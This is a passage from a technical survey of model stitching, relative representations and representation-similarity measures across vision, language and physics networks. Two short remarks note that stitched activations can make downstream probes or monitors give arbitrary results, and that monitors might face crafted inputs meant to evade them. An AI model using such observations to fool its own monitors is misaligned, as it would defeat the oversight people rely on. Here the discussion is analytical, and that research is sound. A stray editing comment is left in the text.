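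In another test, the source network had learned only to separate animals from objects. The first half of its layers still worked about as well as the original layers in a network that distinguishes ten classes, including cats and dogs, but its later layers did not. The early layers therefore kept distinctions that the source network's own labels did not require.

The stitching penalty depends on which network supplies the early layers, so stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Early layers from wider networks improved narrower ones, but those from narrower networks made wider ones worse. CKA gives the same score whichever network comes first, so it can show only that the representations differ. Between networks trained on 5,000 and 25,000 images, CKA fell as low as 0 at some layers.

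### Direct matching against task loss

In the same year, Csiszárik and colleagues compared the fitting objectives on three kinds of convolutional network. They stitched together pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Task loss matching recovered nearly all of the receiving network's accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier. Stitching after the first convolution gave the worst result, but still kept 80% of that accuracy. Direct matching also worked at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

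Their results with networks that label 40 attributes of celebrity faces look even better, but need to be compared with guessing. When the source network had been trained on ImageNet instead of faces, task loss matching kept at least 97% of the receiving network's accuracy at every cut. Always guessing the more common answer would keep 87.6%, so a 3-point loss is about a quarter of the receiving network's advantage over guessing.

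Csiszárik and colleagues started training on the task loss from the least-squares solution, because random starting points sometimes led to poor maps. During training, the stitched network's performance improved while R² fell. R² had to fall, at least on the training data, because least squares gives the best possible fit, so the improvement in performance is the informative result. In a separate test, they stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed.

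They also forced the map through a bottleneck of 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Task loss matching did clearly better than least squares at each size. With a small bottleneck, least squares keeps the directions with the most variance, and these were evidently not the directions that the late layers relied on most.

Even so, task loss matching is not necessarily the better way to compare representations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) warns that it can make dissimilar layers look similar by giving the receiving layers activations unlike any they normally get.

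### Vision foundation models

These early experiments mostly used small networks and shared training data. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era*, tried the method on large vision models trained on different data with different objectives. These included DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text, both with 24 layers. The stitching layer was a small neural network with one nonlinear step, applied to each token separately. The main task was classifying satellite images.

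The older objectives did badly at early cuts. Direct matching left very small errors at the cut, but the receiving network's frozen layers amplified them into large differences at the end. The factor κ in Insulla and colleagues' bound measures this kind of amplification. Mai and colleagues attribute the difficulty with task loss training to the gradient's long path through frozen layers to a randomly initialized map.

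Their remedy has two stages. They first fit T so that the stitched network reproduces the receiving network's final features, meaning its last activations before any classifier. If r̂ stands for the receiving layers from the cut to those features, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \hat r(T(h(x_i))) - \hat r(t(x_i))\rVert^2.$$

They then fine-tune T on the task. With DINOv2 as the source and SigLIP2 as the receiving network, accuracy was as follows.

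| How they trained the stitching layer | Cut at layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1% | 39.4% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| Direct matching, then task loss | 33.1% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Final features, then task loss | 51.7% | 59.8% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

A failed stitch at layer 2 would therefore have been due to the training method. The form of the map also mattered at that depth. With the same two-stage training, a linear stitching layer reached only 26.1% at layer 2, but 69.6% at layer 22, close to the nonlinear result.

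The stitched networks also did better than either original. Stitching at layer 22 gave 71.8% or 72.2%, depending on the direction, while a linear classifier on the original models' final features gets 46.7% from DINOv2 and 53.5% from SigLIP2. Most of that gain comes from training an extra layer on satellite images. With the same layer inserted, DINOv2 stitched to itself reached 69.9% and SigLIP2 stitched to itself reached 68.9%, so combining the two models added only about 2 points to the better control. Mai and colleagues interpret those points as a sign that the models contribute complementary knowledge. The margin was larger at layer 6, but the DINOv2 control there scored 41.5%, less than DINOv2 with nothing inserted, so it was easy to beat.

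The map did not seem to depend much on the task. When Mai and colleagues fitted it to final features on 1.1 million general images instead of satellite images, a linear classifier on the stitched network scored only about 1 point lower on the satellite task.

### Language models from different families

*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined two frozen language models, Pythia and RWKV. Pythia is a transformer, which has direct access to all earlier tokens, while RWKV is a recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size running summary of them. The pair was well suited to stitching because both models have 32 blocks and a width of 4,096 and split text into the same tokens, so each activation in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

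Kotama and colleagues did not fit a map straight from one model to the other. They trained an encoder E and a decoder D for each model, with a shared space between them. Let x_R and x_P be the standardized activations of RWKV and Pythia for the same token, and let z_R and z_P be their normalized encodings. Apart from noise added to the encodings before decoding, the training loss is

$$\lVert D_R(z_R)-x_R\rVert^2 + \lVert D_P(z_P)-x_P\rVert^2 + \lVert z_R-z_P\rVert^2.$$

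The first two terms train each model's decoder to recover that model's own activations, and the third makes the two encodings more similar. Encoding with E_R and then decoding with D_P converts RWKV activations to Pythia activations. One set of encoders and decoders covers all 32 layers.

This design separately measures alignment, which is how closely the two encodings agree, and decodability, which is how much of one model's activations can be recovered from the other's. Two encoders that kept only a single shared direction would be perfectly aligned, but a decoder could recover very little from their output.

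On fresh text, the correlation between the two models' encodings was 0.901 after subtracting the average encoding. Without that step it was 0.965, because both encodings contain a large constant part that carries no information about the token. Decodability was much lower, with an R² of 0.559 from RWKV to Pythia and 0.590 in the other direction. Much of the loss came from encoding and decoding themselves, since doing both within a single model gave an R² of only 0.695 for RWKV and 0.711 for Pythia. When Kotama and colleagues paired the tokens at random, the correlation dropped to zero and R² to about −0.6, so the match depends on the individual tokens.

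A direct affine map did nearly as well as the trained encoders and decoders on five test layers, with R² values of 0.487 and 0.535 compared with 0.558 and 0.576. But when Kotama and colleagues used affine maps to build the stitched model that starts with RWKV, its accuracy on science questions fell by 8 to 23 points. For the model that starts with Pythia, the choice of map made little difference.

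R² also poorly predicted how well the stitched models answered questions. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pythia alone scored 81.0% and RWKV alone scored 67.0%, while guessing would score about 25%.

| Blocks taken from the first model | RWKV to Pythia: R² | SciQ accuracy | Pythia to RWKV: R² | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.570 | 70.9% | 0.552 | 69.2% |
| 9 | 0.555 | 67.7% | 0.517 | 64.6% |
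| 17 | 0.575 | 54.5% | 0.604 | 68.0% |
| 25 | 0.567 | 51.1% | 0.608 | 69.9% |

In the mapping from RWKV to Pythia, R² hardly changed with depth, but accuracy fell by almost 20 points. The roughly 43% of the variance that the mapping misses may contain more of what Pythia's late layers need, or those layers may have less chance to correct the errors. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

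The stitched models did far worse on text unlike the instructions and responses used to fit the map. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. On Wikipedia articles, RWKV has a perplexity of 11.3 and Pythia 16.2. The stitched models with five blocks from the first network had perplexities of 93.9 (RWKV to Pythia) and 45.0 (Pythia to RWKV). An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text reduced the Pythia-to-RWKV perplexity to 21.7, which suggests that much of the increase in that direction came from fitting the original map to a narrow range of text.

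## When stitching succeeds between networks that represent different things

A stitched network can classify nearly every image correctly even when its two halves learned to detect different features. This is possible because the later layers of a classifier tend to gather the activations for each class into a tight cluster, and an affine map can move a modest number of clusters almost anywhere, regardless of what they encode.

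### Why clusters are easy to match

Suppose that the source activations for K classes lie close to the centres a₁, …, a_K, and that the receiving network's activations for the same classes lie close to b₁, …, b_K. The source centres are affinely independent if the K − 1 differences a₂ − a₁, …, a_K − a₁ are linearly independent. This requires at least K − 1 dimensions, and centres chosen at random in that many dimensions practically always meet the condition. A linear map can take any values we like on linearly independent vectors, so some matrix W satisfies

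$$W(a_k - a_1) = b_k - b_1 \quad\text{for every } k.$$

With c = b₁ − Wa₁, the affine map T(a) = Wa + c sends every a_k exactly to b_k. This holds for any receiving centres, regardless of what either network detects.

For example, a source network might recognise background colours while the receiving network recognises handwritten digits. In the images used for stitching, every 0 has a red background, every 1 a green one and every 2 a blue one. The digit network's centres are (2, 1) for 0, (5, 1) for 1 and (2, 5) for 2. The map T(s₁, s₂) = (3s₁ + 2, 4s₂ + 1) makes the stitched network classify the digits correctly. Another affine map, T′(s₁, s₂) = (5 − 3s₁ − 3s₂, 4s₁ + 1), makes it classify every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2 and every 2 as 0.

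| Background | Source centre | After T | After T′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (2, 1), read as 0 | (5, 1), read as 1 |
| Green | (1, 0) | (5, 1), read as 1 | (2, 5), read as 2 |
| Blue | (0, 1) | (2, 5), read as 2 | (2, 1), read as 0 |

The clusters have to be fairly tight. T stretches distances by at most a factor of 4, and the two closest digit centres are 3 apart. If the receiving layers pick the nearest centre, they correctly classify any source activation within 0.375 of its own centre.

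Suppose someone builds a probe that detects closed loops from the digit network's activations, then applies it to the mapped activations. The probe would fire on every red image, including a plain red square.

R² could be high despite this problem. If the colour clusters were single points and 5% of the digit network's variance lay within its clusters, the best affine map would have an R² of 0.95. The unexplained 5% would be everything the digit network encodes about an image beyond its class, such as the digit's slant.

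The guarantee is weaker for 1×1 convolutions, whose single small matrix can't always send each centre where it needs to go.

### Late layers that fit early ones

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. They joined every block of one network to every block of the other, resizing the activations where necessary. They expected each source layer to fit one or two receiving layers at similar depths.

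A source layer could be stitched to nearly every receiving layer at the same relative depth or earlier, with accuracy near 90%. Activations from the end of one network could enter near the beginning of another and pass through most of its layers with little loss of accuracy. Stitching early source layers to late receiving layers worked badly. The same pattern appeared between ResNets with 18 and 34 layers. Stitches involving an untrained network mostly failed, so the stitching layer was not learning the task by itself.

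Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The networks might keep most of the detail in an image all the way through, contrary to the usual view that they discard it. Or the stitching layer might be "hacking" the receiving layers, the team's term for producing activations that those layers classify correctly but would not normally receive.

To test the hacking hypothesis, they trained other stitching layers to reproduce the receiving network's activations, then measured how far each kind of stitch's output was from those activations. The output of stitches trained on the task was usually further away, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had predicted, and they did not consider it conclusive. The stitches trained to reproduce activations did not reach high accuracy on the task, even after 30 passes through the data instead of four.

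### Activations the receiving network never produces

Balogh and Jelasity, in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for something like hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights. A sensible measure of similarity should rate every layer as most similar to itself and, between two networks with the same architecture, match each layer to the one at the same depth. The table shows how often each measure did so.

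| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by stitched accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by fitting error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

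Direct matching could hardly fail within a single network, because leaving a layer's activations unchanged fits them perfectly. The failure of task loss matching is more informative, because it started from the direct matching solution and training on the task moved it away from a perfect match. Between two transformers, none of the measures did well.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that training the map on the task produces out-of-distribution activations, which are unlike those the receiving network computes for ordinary images. In the three-class example, a map could send red images to (−20, −15). The nearest centre is still the one for 0, so the answer is right, but the digit network never produces anything like that point.

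They tested this by training a separate detector for each layer of each network. The detector was itself a classifier. It learned from the layer's activations for CIFAR-10 images, and then from its activations for a large collection of unrelated images, which it had to score differently. The score was the energy,

$$E = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c},$$

where z_c is the detector's output for class c. Balogh and Jelasity then gave the detector stitched activations for ordinary CIFAR-10 images and computed the AUROC for telling them apart from the receiving network's own.

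With task loss matching, most values were close to 1, even though the stitched networks classified well. The main exceptions were early layers matched to themselves or to their counterparts. With direct matching, the stitched networks that classified well also produced activations that the detector could not tell from normal ones.

Probes and monitors downstream of the stitch are fitted to the receiving network's usual activations. If the stitch produces different ones, a probe or monitor may give arbitrary results even while the network's answers remain correct.

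Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching useful as negative evidence, because two layers that fail even this lenient test are probably not interchangeable. That inference holds only if the stitching layer is well trained, as the early stitches of Mai and colleagues showed.

### Colours, birdsong and noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built networks that they knew relied on different information. They trained one to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset on randomly coloured backgrounds, so only the digit's shape was useful. They trained another to identify the colour of plain squares with no digit.

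They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always had the same background colour. The digit network classified 97.8% of these correctly on its own and 99.9% when the colour network supplied the activations for its first residual block.

The colour network's early layers might pass on the shape of the digit even though that network never needed it, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They trained and tested the stitching layer on plain coloured squares, with a receiving network that had learned from greyscale digits and scored 99.0% on them. The stitched network scored 100% at every cut, with the receiving network's ten outputs serving as labels for ten colours. An untrained source network also gave 100%, because colours remain easy to separate after passing through random weights.

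Next they did without a source network. They drew one random vector for each class, added noise to make a cluster of artificial activations, and trained a stitching layer to feed these into a working classifier. This succeeded with the digit network, and then with a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet stitch and of stitches between 50-layer networks. Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs repainted so that texture no longer helps to identify the object and a network must rely on shape.

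| Source and receiving network | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final linear layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise clusters to ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet to Stylized | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized to ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
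| ImageNet (ten classes) to birdsong | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |

Smith and colleagues used the receiving network's accuracy on its own task as the baseline. For the network trained on Stylized ImageNet, they instead used its accuracy on ordinary photographs because it was higher.

The birdsong result is less striking than it sounds. The receiving network had learned to identify ten kinds of bird from spectrograms of their songs, and the stitched network used that network's outputs to label photographs. It beat the baseline only at the last cut, where only a linear readout remains. There the stitching layer and the readout together amount to a new linear classifier on the ImageNet features, as in the case Insulla and colleagues noted. The noise result is harder to dismiss, since the stitch worked even with several of the receiving network's blocks after it.

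Smith and colleagues attribute their results to clustering. To test this, they widened the noise clusters for a digit network cut before its third block. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% as the cluster radius increased from 0.5 to 1. The drop is small but in the direction their explanation predicts.

They also tried the relabelling from the three-class example on a digit network. They stitched the network to itself and trained the stitching layer to make it call each 0 a 1, each 1 a 2, and so on. This worked at later cuts but less well at early ones. Any network that tells a 0 from a 1 must represent them differently, yet by the usual criterion their representations would count as compatible.

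Some stitches failed, as the table shows. Smith and colleagues point out that the failures may be due to short training, poorly separated source activations or the lack of any suitable linear map, and that accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish between these causes.

The results also weaken the claim that stitching can show which of two representations is better. The colour network's representation improved the digit network, so by that claim it should be the better one. But on the same images, putting the digit network's early layers into the colour network raised the colour network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, which implies the opposite. Even stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitching layer itself was improving performance.

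The plain squares and noise clusters depart from the procedure of Bansal and colleagues, who used one task throughout, so a defender of stitching could object to those tests. But the method also failed on the images with matching digits and colours, which stay within that procedure. Successful stitching therefore shows only that the source activations contain enough information to get the answers right on the images tested, not that the networks would still agree if the background colours changed.

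### Repairs that match more than the answers

Restricting the stitching layer does not solve the problem. Smith and colleagues penalized the size of the layer's weights while stitching a colour network into a digit network. Under a mild penalty, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or above. Stronger penalties broke many of these stitches, but they also broke stitches from the colour network to itself.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching. To test it, they removed more and more of a layer's low-variance directions and checked whether the stitched accuracy tracked the resulting drop in a linear probe's accuracy. Direct matching tracked this drop better than linear CKA in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture. However, direct matching can be too strict, because it penalizes errors that would not affect the later layers' output.

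Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a compromise called functional latent alignment. The stitched network has to imitate the receiving network's activations at the cut and at the later layers, up to the last one before the classifier. If t_l(x) is the receiving network's activation at layer l and t̂_l(x) is the stitched network's, the loss for each input is

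$$\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l\,\frac{\lVert \hat t_l(x) - t_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert t_l(x)\rVert},$$

where the cut is at layer j, the classifier is layer k, and the weights C_l add up to 1. By default they are all equal. Putting all the weight on the last term would give something close to the final-feature matching of Mai and colleagues.

The cluster argument applies to both objectives. If colour and digit always go together in the training images, a map from colour clusters to digit clusters will reproduce the receiving network's activations at the cut and at every later layer, apart from variation within each class.

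Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed this with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one source network on images with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class. Without that pixel, the network did little better than guessing. They stitched it into an ordinary network and measured how closely the stitched network's class probabilities agreed with the ordinary network's. Agreement was high at late cuts with task loss matching, direct matching and functional latent alignment.

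Their main proposal, invariance-aware stitching, changes the training images instead of the loss. For each image x, they start from random noise and adjust it over 200 steps until the source network represents it almost exactly as it represents x. The new image x′ has to satisfy

$$\frac{\lVert h(x') - h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert} \le \rho$$

for a small tolerance ρ, where h is the source activation at the cut. They train the stitching layer on the new images, with the receiving network's response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

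In the colour example, x might be a 0 on a red background and x′ a red image with meaningless speckle in place of the digit. The colour network maps both images to (0, 0), while the digit network maps x to (2, 1) but x′ to perhaps (3, 4). The stitching layer therefore learns to send (0, 0) to (3, 4), which the digit network classifies as a 2, so the stitched network fails on the real image, x. If both networks discarded the same information, x and x′ would have the same target and this failure would not occur.

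The method works only with training objectives that use the receiving network's own response. If the stitching layer learns from the label of x instead, it makes no difference that the receiving network responds differently to x′.

With the new images, agreement fell to chance for the source network that relied on the added pixel. It fell less for a source network that differed only in its random seed, and least when a network was its own source. Athanasiadis and colleagues also added the telltale pixels to the stitching images of two networks that had never seen them. Under ordinary stitching, the stitch learned to use the pixels with every training objective. Under the invariance-aware version, this effect was much smaller and often almost absent, although some of it remained in transformers when the stitch was trained on the receiving network's output probabilities.

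They also revisited an earlier finding that ordinary networks are functionally similar to robust ones, which are trained to resist small image changes designed to cause mistakes. Ordinary stitching supported the finding, but the stricter test showed clear differences, with robust networks more like one another than like ordinary ones.

A low score on this test is hard to interpret, however, because the new images look like noise, and two networks could disagree on them while agreeing on every image anyone would show them in practice. A monitor may need to handle such images if someone is trying to evade it, but perhaps not otherwise. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard of similarity exists to check against. They tested only image classifiers. In one large transformer, training on output probabilities failed even when they stitched the network to itself.

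Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, takes another route and intervenes on the activations in both directions. Grant's objection to ordinary stitching is that it can draw on directions that have no effect on the source network's own behaviour, and that it has to produce only a few activations that work. The alternative learns a matrix Q for each network, consisting of a rotation or reflection and a uniform rescaling. It then replaces some of the rotated coordinates of network B with those of network A:

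$$h_{\text{new}} = Q_B^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big).$$

D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to replace and zeros elsewhere. In one of Grant's tasks, a network sees some symbols and has to produce the same number of responses. If A has seen three symbols and B has seen seven, B should produce three responses after the swap. The same should hold from B to A, and for swaps within each network. The transferred coordinates have to work as the count in both networks while the rest of B's state stays unchanged, so a map that only leads to the right class would not be enough.

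### What to compare a stitched score with

Interpreting a stitched network's score requires a self-stitching control for each of the two original networks. Mai and colleagues found that DINOv2 stitched into SigLIP2 at layer 14 identified aircraft models with 87.6% accuracy. This was well above the 79.3% for DINOv2 stitched to itself, but slightly below the 88.1% for SigLIP2 stitched to itself. With only the DINOv2 control, the result would have looked like a gain from combining the two networks.

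The particle physics study *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* shows how much these controls can change the interpretation. Its networks separate jets produced by top quarks from ordinary background jets. One, ParT, takes every particle in a jet as input. The other, which I'll call the Lund network, has the same architecture but takes only the splittings along the jet's main branch, about 13 in a typical background jet of 43 particles.

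<!-- Editing note: the sentence above must not use the first person; replace "which I'll call the Lund network here" with "the Lund network". -->

The study measures background rejection, the number of background jets for each one wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts half of the top-quark jets. Without stitching, ParT reaches 291 and the Lund network reaches 136. The table shows what fraction of the source network's rejection each stitch kept.

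| Cut after block | ParT to Lund | ParT to itself | Lund to ParT | Lund to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 29% | 94% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 56% | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 91% | 93% | 99.8% | 99% |

Most of the loss in the first row comes from the stitching procedure, since ParT keeps only 29% when stitched to itself at the same depth. The 20% is therefore weak evidence that the Lund network can't use ParT's early activations.

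The controls also indicate that the Lund network's weakness lies in the activations its early layers produce. ParT's late layers did at least as well with those activations as the Lund network's own late layers did, yet the result never exceeded 136.

Rai and Ganguly, who ran the study, could check this diagnosis because they already knew what the main branch leaves out. When they rebuilt the Lund network to read every splitting, its own rejection rose to 248, and the rejection of its stitch into ParT after block 5 rose from 136 to 242.

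The choice of score mattered as much as the controls. When performance was measured by AUROC, every stitch kept at least 97.7% of the receiving network's performance, and the difference between the two representations almost disappeared. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a large difference at the strict thresholds a monitor needs to keep false alarms rare.

Rai and Ganguly trained five pairs of networks from different random seeds. On a second task, telling quark jets from gluon jets, results from stitches before block 5 varied widely between seeds. After block 1, the stitch from the Lund network to ParT had an average rejection of 15.1 with a standard deviation of 8.2, so a single pair could easily have given half or one and a half times that average.

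## Relative representations and other shared coordinate systems

Stitching ten networks to one another in both directions takes 90 maps, one for each ordered pair. A shared coordinate system needs only ten conversions, one per network, and a classifier or probe built on the shared coordinates could then work with all ten.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, proposed a conversion that involves no fitting:

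1. Choose K example inputs, called anchors, and run them through every network.
2. For each new input, compute the cosine similarity between its activation and the activation of each anchor.
3. Train the later component, such as a classifier, on these K numbers instead of the activation.
4. To switch to another network, compute the K numbers from that network's activations, using the same anchors, and give them to the trained component.

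If h(x) is the activation for input x and a₁, …, a_K are the anchors, the relative representation of x is

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(h(x),h(a_1)),\,\dots,\,\cos(h(x),h(a_K))\big), \qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Moschella and colleagues call this zero-shot stitching because joining the networks requires no further training. The later component can also be a probe, and researchers have since tried these anchored probes on language models.

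Suppose a network's activation is (4, 3) for an input and (2, 0) and (3, 4) for two anchors. The input's cosine similarity to the first anchor is (4×2 + 3×0)/(5×2) = 0.8, and to the second it is (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5) = 0.96. The table shows the same calculation after the 53-degree rotation and the tenfold stretch from the first section, and after subtracting 3 from every first coordinate.

| Space | Input | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Relative representation |
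|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 3) | (2, 0) | (3, 4) | (0.80, 0.96) |
| Rotated | (0, 5) | (1.2, 1.6) | (−1.4, 4.8) | (0.80, 0.96) |
| First coordinate times ten | (40, 3) | (20, 0) | (30, 4) | (0.997, 0.998) |
| Shifted | (1, 3) | (−1, 0) | (0, 4) | (−0.32, 0.95) |

Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles, so they leave relative representations unchanged, but a general affine map does not. Moschella and colleagues assume that separately trained networks differ by an angle-preserving map, and they rely on normalization layers to keep the activations centred. Assuming an angle-preserving map is strong because, under Lee and Kondor's theorem, even two networks with identical outputs may differ by any invertible matrix.

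The conversion also loses information. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (4, 3) and (8, 6) get the same coordinates. If there are fewer anchors than dimensions, some directions are lost too. With 300 anchors in a 768-dimensional layer, there are at least 468 directions that a probe can no longer read separately.

### Results across seeds, languages and architectures

The first test used two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, which share about 20,000 words. In the original coordinates, a word's two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. With 300 random words as anchors, this rose to 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was usually the same word.

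Moschella and colleagues trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, from different random seeds and combined the first half of one with the second half of another. In the original coordinates, this raised the average error from 1.58 to 100.56. In relative coordinates, the error rose from 2.78 to 8.16. Relative coordinates therefore made swapping much less harmful, but the autoencoders that used them were less accurate even before the swap. Training on relative coordinates hurt image classifiers less, lowering their scores by at most 2.2 points.

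The next table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100 for different languages and architectures. For the languages, the anchors were English reviews and their machine translations.

| Encoder and classifier | Task | Relative, no swap | Relative, swapped | Original coordinates, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | Positive or negative review | 90.1 | 82.8 | 43.7 |
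| French to English | Positive or negative review | 90.1 | 78.5 | 54.4 |
| Japanese to English | Positive or negative review | 90.1 | 65.7 | 48.7 |
| Different text transformers | Positive or negative review | 85.1 | 72.4 | 49.6 |
| Different text transformers | Star rating | 48.9 | 33.2 | 19.0 |
| Two vision transformers | 20 groups of objects | 91.9 | 81.4 | 6.2 |
| Two vision transformers | 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.9 | 44.7 | 0.1 |

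Relative coordinates made the networks much more compatible, but swapping still lowered scores by at least 7 points in every row. Scores fell more when the task required finer distinctions. The same pair of vision transformers lost about 10% of its score on 20 broad groups and over 40% on 1,000 classes.

### Fitting a map from the same anchors

Relative representations require the later component to learn the new coordinates from the start, so an existing probe cannot use them. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using the paired anchors to fit a map directly from one network's activations to the other's. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), treats these as two families of methods, one that converts each network separately and one that links a particular pair. The second family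 again needs a map for every pair, but it works with existing classifiers and probes.

The procedure is a form of direct matching. Maiorca and colleagues pad the narrower activations with zeros, rescale each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the anchors, and fit an orthogonal, linear or affine map. They then apply a linear classifier, trained on the receiving network's activations, to the mapped activations. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over many pairs of pretrained encoders.

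| Task | No swap | Relative | Orthogonal map | Linear map | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 95 | 80 | 93 | 88 | 92 |
| CIFAR-100 images, 100 classes | 76 | 30 | 71 | 62 | 68 |
| TREC questions | 87 | 36 | 79 | 74 | 82 |
| AG News articles | 73 | 39 | 66 | 62 | 65 |

Although every orthogonal map is also linear, the linear maps did worse than the orthogonal ones because there were only about as many anchors as dimensions, so an unrestricted matrix could also fit the noise. The orthogonal restriction largely prevents this. The affine maps probably did better than the linear ones because they were fitted by gradient descent rather than exact least squares. The added offset probably had little effect, since the best least-squares offset is zero when both sets of anchors have mean zero.

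Maiorca and colleagues conclude that these encoders differ mostly by an orthogonal map. They conclude that autoencoders are related by a broader class of maps, since affine maps reproduced the receiving activations more closely than orthogonal ones did. But the difference was small. On MNIST digits, the cosine similarity was 0.94 for affine maps and 0.90 for orthogonal ones, and the reconstructed images had the same error to two decimal places.

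They also translated between text and pictures from the same news stories. Some classifiers trained on picture activations did better on translated text activations than on picture activations. They fitted the map without class labels, so it could not have learned the task as a stitching layer trained on task loss can. But the classifiers may have done better only because the text made the topic clearer, and the result does not show that the text activations preserved information specific to the pictures.

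### Whitening and learned anchors

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, by Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), tries to keep the single conversion per network without the assumption about angles. It replaces cosine similarity with

$$s(x,a) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu),$$

where x and a now stand for the activations of the input and the anchor, μ is the network's average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. Subtracting μ removes any shift. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ cancels any stretch, an operation called whitening.

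The proof is short. Suppose a second network's activations are Ax + c, with A invertible. Its average is Aμ + c and its covariance is AΣAᵀ, so its score is

$$(x-\mu)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A\,(a-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

In the two-anchor example, suppose the activations have mean (2, 1), variances 4 and 1, and no correlation. The input then has scores of −2 and 6.5. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold changes the mean to (20, 1) and the first variance to 400 but leaves the scores unchanged.

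Covariance estimates are noisy, and inverting them magnifies directions with little variance. Svendsen and colleagues therefore multiply the estimated covariance by 0.85 and add 15% of the average variance in every direction. The resulting loss of invariance can be substantial, although they describe it as slight. With this adjustment, the scores in the example are −1.63 and 5.43 before the stretch and −0.06 and 0.73 after it. The adjustment most affects directions with much less variance than average.

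The second change replaces each anchor with a weighted average of many paired examples, using the same weights in every network. Since the weights add up to 1, an affine map sends the average of the examples to the average of their mapped versions, so the anchors still correspond. Training spreads the anchors out and keeps them from pointing in similar directions. An optional term also pulls together the coordinates of the same input in different networks. This training did not include the network used for testing.

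With 300 anchors and the optional term, the improvements were large:

| Test | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitening | Encoder's own classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet images, vision transformer's classifier (20 groups) | 53.1 | 78.3 | 81.6 |
| French reviews, German classifier | 67.4 | 92.2 | 93.8 |

Svendsen and colleagues also tested four small language models on sentences generated from templates. They measured how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another model's relative coordinates was the same sentence. This rate rose from 0.3–10% to 82–96%, depending on the pair of models.

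Neither change achieved this alone. Whitening with random anchors often gave lower accuracy than the original method, and learned anchors made little difference with cosine similarity. Learned anchors also need more paired data, with performance levelling off at around 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, compared with 300 for the random anchors. One could also fit a map directly with that many pairs, but the experiments compare the method only with the original relative representations.

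### Maps fitted without pairs

Researchers can usually run the same text through two language models, so paired representations are easy to collect. This is impossible if they have only stored vectors from a model they cannot run. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this case with vec2vec, a method for translating text embeddings (here, one vector for a whole passage) between models. It learns from one million embeddings per model, with different texts used for each model.

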